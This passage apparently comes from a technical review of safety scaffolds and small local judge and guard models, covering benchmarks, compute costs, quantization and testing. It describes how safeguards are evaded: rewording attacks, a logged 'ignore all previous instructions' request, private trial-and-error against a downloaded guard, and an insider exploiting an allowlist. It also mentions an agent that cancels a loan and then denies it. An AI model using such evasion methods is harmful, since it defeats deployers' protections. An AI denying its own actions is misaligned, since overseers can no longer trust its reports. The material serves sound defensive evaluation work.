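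*Enmo Safety* found no significant effect from adding a safety scaffold to Claude Haiku 4.5. With the final version of the scaffold, the model got three items right that the bare model had gotten wrong, and two wrong that the bare model had gotten right. Each benchmark had only 25 items, so this null result is weak evidence that the scaffold has no effect. The bare model had also refused every harmful request on three of the benchmarks, so the scaffold could not improve on it there.

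### Why the average effects often look small

These results seem to conflict with Gringras, who found that two common scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than a point. The table compares how much the average score and a single model's score changed between set-ups, in percentage points. The averages in the last three rows cover only models that ran in every set-up.

| Test | What researchers scored | Range of averages | Range for one strongly affected model |
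|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answering tests | Answers, mostly to ordinary questions | 7 | At least 19 (Llama 4, sycophancy items) |
| Bank | Actions for ordinary customers | 5 | 12 |
| Chemistry, without rewording | Answers to harmful requests | 35 | 70 |
| Hidden instructions, three scaffolds | Actions under attack | 22 | 42 |
| Risky coding tasks | Actions under attack | 8 | 49 |

Only the broad pattern matters here, because the rows use different measures and noise alone creates a small gap between the best and worst scores. In every row, at least one model's score changed much more than the average. This removes much of the conflict, because Gringras also found large changes in opposite directions for particular models.

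Average results across models changed a lot in two of the tests, and hostile inputs are a likely reason. In the chemistry study, STELLA hardly changed the four models' average compliance with plain requests (5% without it, 4% with it). When an automated attack reworded the requests, average compliance was 18% without STELLA and 49% with it. The models, the scaffold and the underlying requests were the same, so a scaffold that looks harmless in an ordinary test can still make an attacker's work much easier.

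But hostile inputs don't always have this effect. Excluding GLM-5.3, the averages on the risky coding tasks are between 59% and 63% in all five scaffolds. Those scaffolds were all built for similar coding work, whereas the scientific ones differ more in design.

Whether a study scores actions or answers explains less about the size of the effects. Scaffolds changed actions only modestly in the bank study and changed answers enormously in the chemistry study. Scoring actions does reveal failures that scoring answers would miss, such as when the assistant cancels a loan and then denies it.

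The findings are therefore compatible. A common scaffold probably won't change safety much for a typical model with ordinary users. But an organisation deploys one particular model with one particular scaffold, and may face attackers, so the average is a poor guide to its risk.

### What to retest after a change

Changing the model inside a scaffold requires running the full set of tests, even if the new model is safer by itself. In *EvoSafeHarness*, a scaffold that was strict enough for one model blocked too much when used with another. If the same model is also the reviewer, changing it changes both the agent and the reviewer, so the reviewer needs its own test on permitted actions.

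After a prompt change, the most useful test cases are those where the agent should stop or ask for permission, because an instruction to finish the job can override its caution. If the change affects how the model gets the policy, such as replacing the full manual with a search, the team also needs test cases that depend on rarely used sections and exceptions.

A change to memory needs tests that span at least two sessions. The tester plants misleading text in one session, then makes an ordinary request in a later one that could trigger it. A test that starts from an empty memory each time can't find this problem. The team should also rerun ordinary cases with a long, harmless history, because such a history slightly raised violations in the bank.

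A new tool adds actions that the agent can misuse and text that it may wrongly trust. Tests should cover both, along with any code that is supposed to block forbidden calls. Tests are still needed after a tool is removed, because most of the harm remained when tools were disabled in the scientific scaffolds.

All of these tests need both permitted and forbidden requests, several runs of each case, and a record of executed actions. Comparing the results with those of the model alone shows whether a failure appeared only after the scaffold was added. If six cases that used to pass now fail and none has improved, chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.03). A single new failure is weak statistical evidence, but if it involves a forbidden payment or a leaked password, someone should read the log before the change goes live.

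## What does it take to run a scaffolded small judge locally?

The hardware is easy to provide. One good graphics card can screen 10,000 messages a day with a 4-billion-parameter judge, even if the scaffold makes twelve calls per message. It is harder to do the work a provider would otherwise handle, such as testing each version of the model and noticing when people have found a way to evade it.

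### Why run a judge locally, and what is lost?

For the office with clause 7, the main reason to run the judge locally is privacy. The judge reads staff email, including descriptions of unpatched flaws, and a local judge sends none of this to another company. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, also list shorter delays, resilience and compliance with rules about where data may go. A bank under such rules could use its own servers to run the open-weight models that Huyut tested.

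Cost is a good reason to run the judge locally only when message volume is high. If a hosted judge costs one cent per message, an organisation that screens 10,000 messages a day would recover the price of a $2,000 machine in 20 days. At 100 messages a day, the same organisation would need five and a half years. Neither figure includes staff time.

A provider sees traffic from many customers, so it can notice a new trick in one customer's traffic and block it for all. It may also run its own filters around the model. A local judge has neither benefit unless its owner supplies a substitute. Zhou and colleagues also point out that anyone who can change the weights can weaken the model's safety training. A local model stays the same until its owner changes it, which makes testing easier, but it misses the provider's improvements.

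### Four decisions and a log

SafeShield, the scaffold that Zhou and colleagues built around a 4-billion-parameter chatbot, organises safety into four decisions:

| Decision | Question | How the system decides |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Should this request go any further? | A list of harmless patterns, a list of forbidden patterns and a trained detector |
| Routing | What kind of request is it? | The model compares it with similar labelled examples |
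| Evidence | Is there a good enough source for the answer? | A search, with a minimum confidence score |
| Release | Should the user see this reply? | Two checks for harmful content, one for consistency between repeated answers, and one against the source |

The system logs every decision, including decisions to let something through, along with the rule or score behind it, the evidence consulted, the outcome and the time. In one entry, a pattern rule blocked a request to "ignore all previous instructions" and explain how to make a bomb. In another, a question about the capital of France passed every stage in 917 milliseconds.

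On 400 harmful requests, the full system produced one harmful reply. It produced 27 without the admission stage and 66 without admission or release, about as many as the bare model (63). Removing only the release checks didn't change the result, because admission had already stopped nearly all the harmful requests. This test included no harmless requests, so it doesn't measure over-refusal, which was about 10% in the researchers' other test.

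The admission stage cut the average time per request from 4 seconds to 0.3 seconds because rejected requests end early. Most ordinary requests are harmless and go through every stage, so a buyer's average would probably be longer than 0.3 seconds.

### Removing one connection

The release stage normally compares a reply with the passages the search found. Zhou and colleagues left the search, the model and the release checks in place but hid the passages from the release stage. Across 200 replies, the share of correct release decisions fell from 96.0% to 69.5%.

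Nearly all the new errors were good replies that the system blocked. The share of blocked replies rose from 5.5% to 34.0%, while the replies it released were about as faithful to their sources as before (95.5% against 95.8%). A release check that approved replies when it had nothing to compare them with would instead have let unsupported replies through.

No component was faulty in this experiment, so testing the search and the release check separately would have found nothing wrong. The same was true when the researchers recorded the admission stage's rejections without enforcing them. A team that swaps one part of a judge therefore has to rerun the whole system. If the office installs a new search tool and clause 7 no longer reaches the prompt, the model will still answer both questions, but without the policy.

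SafeShield is a prototype that treats every request separately, so these results don't cover someone who spreads a harmful request over several messages. On the researchers' own harder set of 600 cases, it handled 83% correctly overall, 81% of the harmful or adversarial requests, and 70% of the cases about whether a reply was safe to release. When the search finds no good source, the model answers without one instead of abstaining. The experiments used one main backbone model and didn't test a larger one in the same scaffold, so they don't show whether the scaffold replaces scale. The researchers also didn't test whether human auditors could use the log.

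### Computation, memory and time

A model does roughly two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter and each token. Twelve calls of 1,500 tokens to a 4-billion-parameter model therefore take

12 × 1,500 × 2 × (4 × 10⁹) = 1.44 × 10¹⁴ operations.

One such call to a dense model with 120 billion parameters, meaning one that uses all of them for every token, takes

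1,500 × 2 × (120 × 10⁹) = 3.6 × 10¹⁴ operations.

The scaffolded small model needs 40% as much computation as the large one, and would need the same amount if it made 30 calls per message. At 10,000 messages a day, the small model needs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations, which take four hours on a card that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second.

The comparison changes if the larger model uses only some of its parameters on each token (a mixture of experts), as the 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 does.

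| Model | Operations per 1,500-token call | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, dense | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 8 GB | 2 GB |
| 26 billion, 3.8 billion active | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 52 GB | 13 GB |
| 120 billion, dense | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ | 240 GB | 60 GB |

One call to the 26-billion-parameter model takes slightly less computation than one call to the small model, so a twelve-call scaffold around the small model takes about twelve times as much as a single call to the larger one. The small model's remaining advantage is that it needs less memory. An organisation with a 24-gigabyte card should try the larger model with a single question before it builds a scaffold. The table doesn't include the memory needed for the text being processed and the search index.

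Putting the policy and the message before the question in each prompt saves a lot of computation. Suppose they make up 1,200 of the 1,500 tokens and are the same in all twelve calls. The software can then process them once and reuse the result, which reduces the total from 18,000 tokens to 1,200 + 12 × 300 = 4,800.

Reading a prompt is much faster than writing a reply, because the hardware can process many prompt tokens at once. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a judge that writes a single token, "allow" or "block", and whose requests share a long prompt prefix. Its median time was 19 to 25 milliseconds at loads of 5 to 50 requests per second.

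A judge takes far longer to answer if it reasons in writing first, because the hardware has to read all the active weights from memory for each token. A 4-billion-parameter model compressed to 2 gigabytes, on a machine that moves 200 gigabytes per second, can write at most 100 tokens per second. A 500-token explanation therefore takes at least five seconds, and twelve in a row take at least a minute, although independent questions can run in parallel. Some small judges need to reason in writing, as Qwen3-4B did in Putta and colleagues' fact-checking scaffold.

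Published prices are little help in estimating local costs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports that the best hosted decision model in the HateDecide tests came within 1.6 points of the best commercial language model on one dataset and cost about 97% less. But Paschalides and colleagues did not assign a price to their local runs.

### Small models trained as guards

A guard model is a judge trained to detect harmful content. It usually needs only one call, so it is the main alternative to a scaffold around a general model.

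*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard model with 3 billion parameters from the French company Mistral. The model receives a text and a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?", and returns a probability. According to Mistral, it runs on one 16-gigabyte graphics card. Mistral's guide *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* explains that the company offers no hosted version, so users have to host the model themselves.

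The training is meant to correct a problem that Zhang and colleagues found, in which models judge whether a text is bad regardless of the question they are asked. The developers paired the same harmful text with a question whose answer is yes and a closely related one whose answer is no. For example, a text that encourages arson counts as physical violence but not as a neighbouring category of harm. On a set of unfamiliar categories, the base model flagged nothing. Training on public data raised its F1 to 61.1%, and adding generated pairs raised it to 84.4%.

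In Mistral's tests, Shieldstral's average F1 on text was 84.9%, the same as for GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, which has nearly seven times as many parameters. On a second test, of new policies, Shieldstral scored 91.3% and the larger model 94.1%. The larger model writes out its reasoning first, so some of that gap may come from reasoning rather than size. Language models wrote and checked the texts in the second test, so the texts may be cleaner than real messages.

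In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) tested 35 open guards with the same software. They make one of the guards and wrote the Russian tests, so their model's results deserve some caution. The table shows six of the guards. The disguised requests use tricks such as swapped characters or the wrong keyboard layout.

| Guard | Parameters | F1, English requests | Missed, disguised Russian | False alarms, disguised Russian | Median time |
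|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 billion | 0.82 | 13% | 13% | 14 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 0.85 | 21% | 12% | 37 ms |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | 0.85 | 24% | 8% | 15 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 0.86 | 18% | 4% | 97 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 0.86 | 15% | 5% | 153 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 0.71 | 16% | 24% | 86 ms |

The three Qwen3Guard models show the effect of size most clearly. On English requests, the smallest is only a point behind the largest, but on disguised Russian ones it misses more and raises more than twice as many false alarms. Scale seems to matter more on unusual inputs, which a standard English benchmark won't show. Training matters too, since the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 does worse than much smaller models in English. *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guards, concludes that both scale and the choice of base model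 matter.

*GLiGuard* (2026) reports that an even smaller guard, with 0.3 billion parameters, came within 1.7 points of the best average score on harmful prompts. Guards can also run without a graphics card. The one in *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) took about 22 milliseconds on a neural processing unit, a chip designed to run AI models efficiently.

For common harms such as threats or sexual content, a trained guard is probably a better starting point than a general model asked a dozen questions. But it can't replace the code that counts days for clause 7, and nobody has tested Shieldstral on questions like "does the recipient work elsewhere?" The two approaches combine easily, as in SafeShield, whose admission stage includes a trained detector.

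### Sending hard cases to a larger model

Another option is to run a small guard on every input and a larger one only where it would help. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) tried this with the 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3. On one test, the small guard's F1 was 0.670 and the large one's was 0.709. A perfect router, which would use the large guard's verdict only when the large guard was right and the small one was wrong, would reach 0.815 while using that verdict in 5.3% of cases. It would beat the large guard alone because the small guard is sometimes right where the large one is wrong.

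A real router doesn't have the correct answers, so it has to predict which cases are worth sending to the large guard. A small network was trained to do this from the small guard's internal state, which the owner of a local model can read. Over six tests, it sent about 20% of cases to the large guard and was about as accurate as using the large guard on every case. If computation is proportional to model size, and running the small guard once takes 1 unit, this takes 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.6 units per case instead of 8.

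The router chose which cases to escalate much better than a rule based on the small guard's uncertainty. A small model's uncertainty can indicate that it may be wrong, but not whether the larger model would be right. Rao and Callison-Burch's finding that different judges make the same confident mistakes supports this. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) found that, on general questions, adding a second model improved accuracy by 2.1 to 8.2 points over the best single model for the same budget. Allowing more than two models added at most 0.43 points.

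Hard inputs can increase the compute that routing needs, because more of them go to the larger model. In *GLiNER Guard* (2026), a guard with 147 million parameters sent uncertain cases to one with 8 billion. On a multilingual test, the pair reached an F1 of 77.4% when the small guard sent 43% of prompts to the larger one, and 81.1% when it sent 62%.

The office would have to run the larger judge locally too, because the hard cases are often the sensitive messages, and sending those to a hosted model would defeat the purpose of a local setup. People could not review the hard cases without the larger judge, since 20% of 10,000 messages a day is 2,000, which would take 33 hours to read at one minute each.

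People are more useful for reviewing a small share of cases that the system has already sorted. In *HeteroGuard*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) had three different weak judges vote on chatbot replies, and replies flagged by more judges were more likely to be harmful. They recommend the method for triage, not as a complete guardrail. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) separates cases where evidence is missing from those that the policy doesn't cover. Software may be able to fetch missing evidence, but the people responsible for the policy need to decide how to handle cases it doesn't cover.

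### What compression changes

Most local models are compressed by quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. A compressed model can keep its general quality while its safety behaviour changes a lot.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format, using models up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, text quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods. With Q4_K_M, another 4-bit format, refusals changed by less than 3 points for every model, so the number of bits alone doesn't determine the risk.

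*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found a similarly uneven pattern in Qwen3-4B. Basic 4-bit compression barely changed how well the model followed instructions (83% before, 82% after), but its compliance with requests to deceive rose from 43% to 54%. Its compliance with other harmful requests rose from 15% to 19%, which could be chance with 300 prompts. With AWQ, another compression method, that rate fell to 11%. A model with 1.7 billion parameters fared much worse after compression, and 42% of its replies to harmful requests became repetitive nonsense.

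Accuracy tests would miss such changes. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), the model whose medical accuracy best survived 4-bit compression also had the largest drop in refusals, 17.8%. Compressing the KV cache, the memory a model uses for the current text, carries a separate risk. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) found that safety behaviour broke down at between 6 and 2 bits, depending on the model.

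The evidence is mixed. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) cites work in which moderate compression improved resistance to attacks, and other work in which smaller models varied more than larger ones.

Nearly all these studies measured whether chatbots refuse, which is different from whether a judge's verdicts are correct. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) did study compressed safety judges. The mathematical guarantee on their error rate was best at 2 bits on two datasets and at 4 bits on two others. But a smaller judge gets a better guarantee for the same error rate, so this doesn't show that the 2-bit judges made fewer mistakes. A deployer should assume that compression could change a judge's verdicts in either direction, and choose the cut-off again after compressing it.

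### Attackers with their own copy

Someone who downloads the same open guard can try thousands of wordings in private and send only the one that works. If each wording has an independent 2% chance of getting past the judge, 100 attempts give an 87% chance of finding at least one that does. If the judge were hosted, the provider would have a record of these attempts and could block the account.

A low miss rate on ordinary messages doesn't show that a judge can withstand a determined attacker. Oblakov and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test attacks that adapt to their released weights. Shi, Wang and colleagues, in *EASE*, cite evidence that small chat models are easier to manipulate than large ones. Testing only the full model isn't enough if a compressed copy will be used, because Agnihotri and colleagues found text that made the full model more cautious but not its compressed copy.

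In the office, the most likely attacker is an employee, who may be able to read the scaffold's prompts and settings. This is dangerous with some designs, such as SafeShield, which admits any request that matches its list of harmless patterns, even if the trained detector would have rejected it. Someone who knew the list could write a harmful request that matches it, and the release stage's two checks for harmful content would then have to catch it.

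Taking facts from sources the sender can't edit is a sounder defence than keeping the prompts and cut-offs private, though privacy does slow an attacker down. If the date of 3 September comes from the supplier's notice and the recipient's employer from the mail system, no wording in the email can change the 85 days or the address. The judgment about usable detail can still be manipulated, so a second judge or a human check helps most there.

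### What to test and log

The team should test the exact compressed file on the machine that will run it, and compare its results with the original model's on the same labelled messages. It should also remove each input in turn, such as the policy clause or the recipient's address, and check whether the system passes the message, blocks it or asks for help. It should check the same thing when the machine fails or falls behind at a busy hour. Someone with a copy of the model should spend a few days trying to get forbidden messages past the whole scaffold.

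Input formats need their own check because a model can produce verdicts from wrongly formatted input without visibly failing. This happened to Lee, Lee and colleagues, who had to recompute all their results after a reader discovered the formatting error in their smaller guard's input.

SafeShield's log is a good example of what to record. A local deployer should also record the versions of the model file, policy, prompts and code, each answer's probability, and any human correction. The team can then rerun an old decision and find out which change altered the result. Because the log will contain the private messages that were the reason for running the judge locally, it needs restricted access and a deletion date.

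Reading the flagged messages reveals the judge's false alarms but not the violations it missed. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 daily messages are violations, and that the judge catches 90% of them and passes 90% of the other messages. About one in 900 passed messages would be a violation, so a person who reads 100 random passed messages a day would find one roughly every nine days. At that rate, the person would notice far too late if the judge stopped working properly.

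Planted test messages work much faster. If the team sends 50 known violations through the system each day, a judge working normally flags about 45, while one whose sensitivity has dropped to 70% flags about 35. That difference is too large to be chance, so the team would know the same day. The team needs to rewrite the planted messages regularly, preferably in the style of violations the judge has recently missed.
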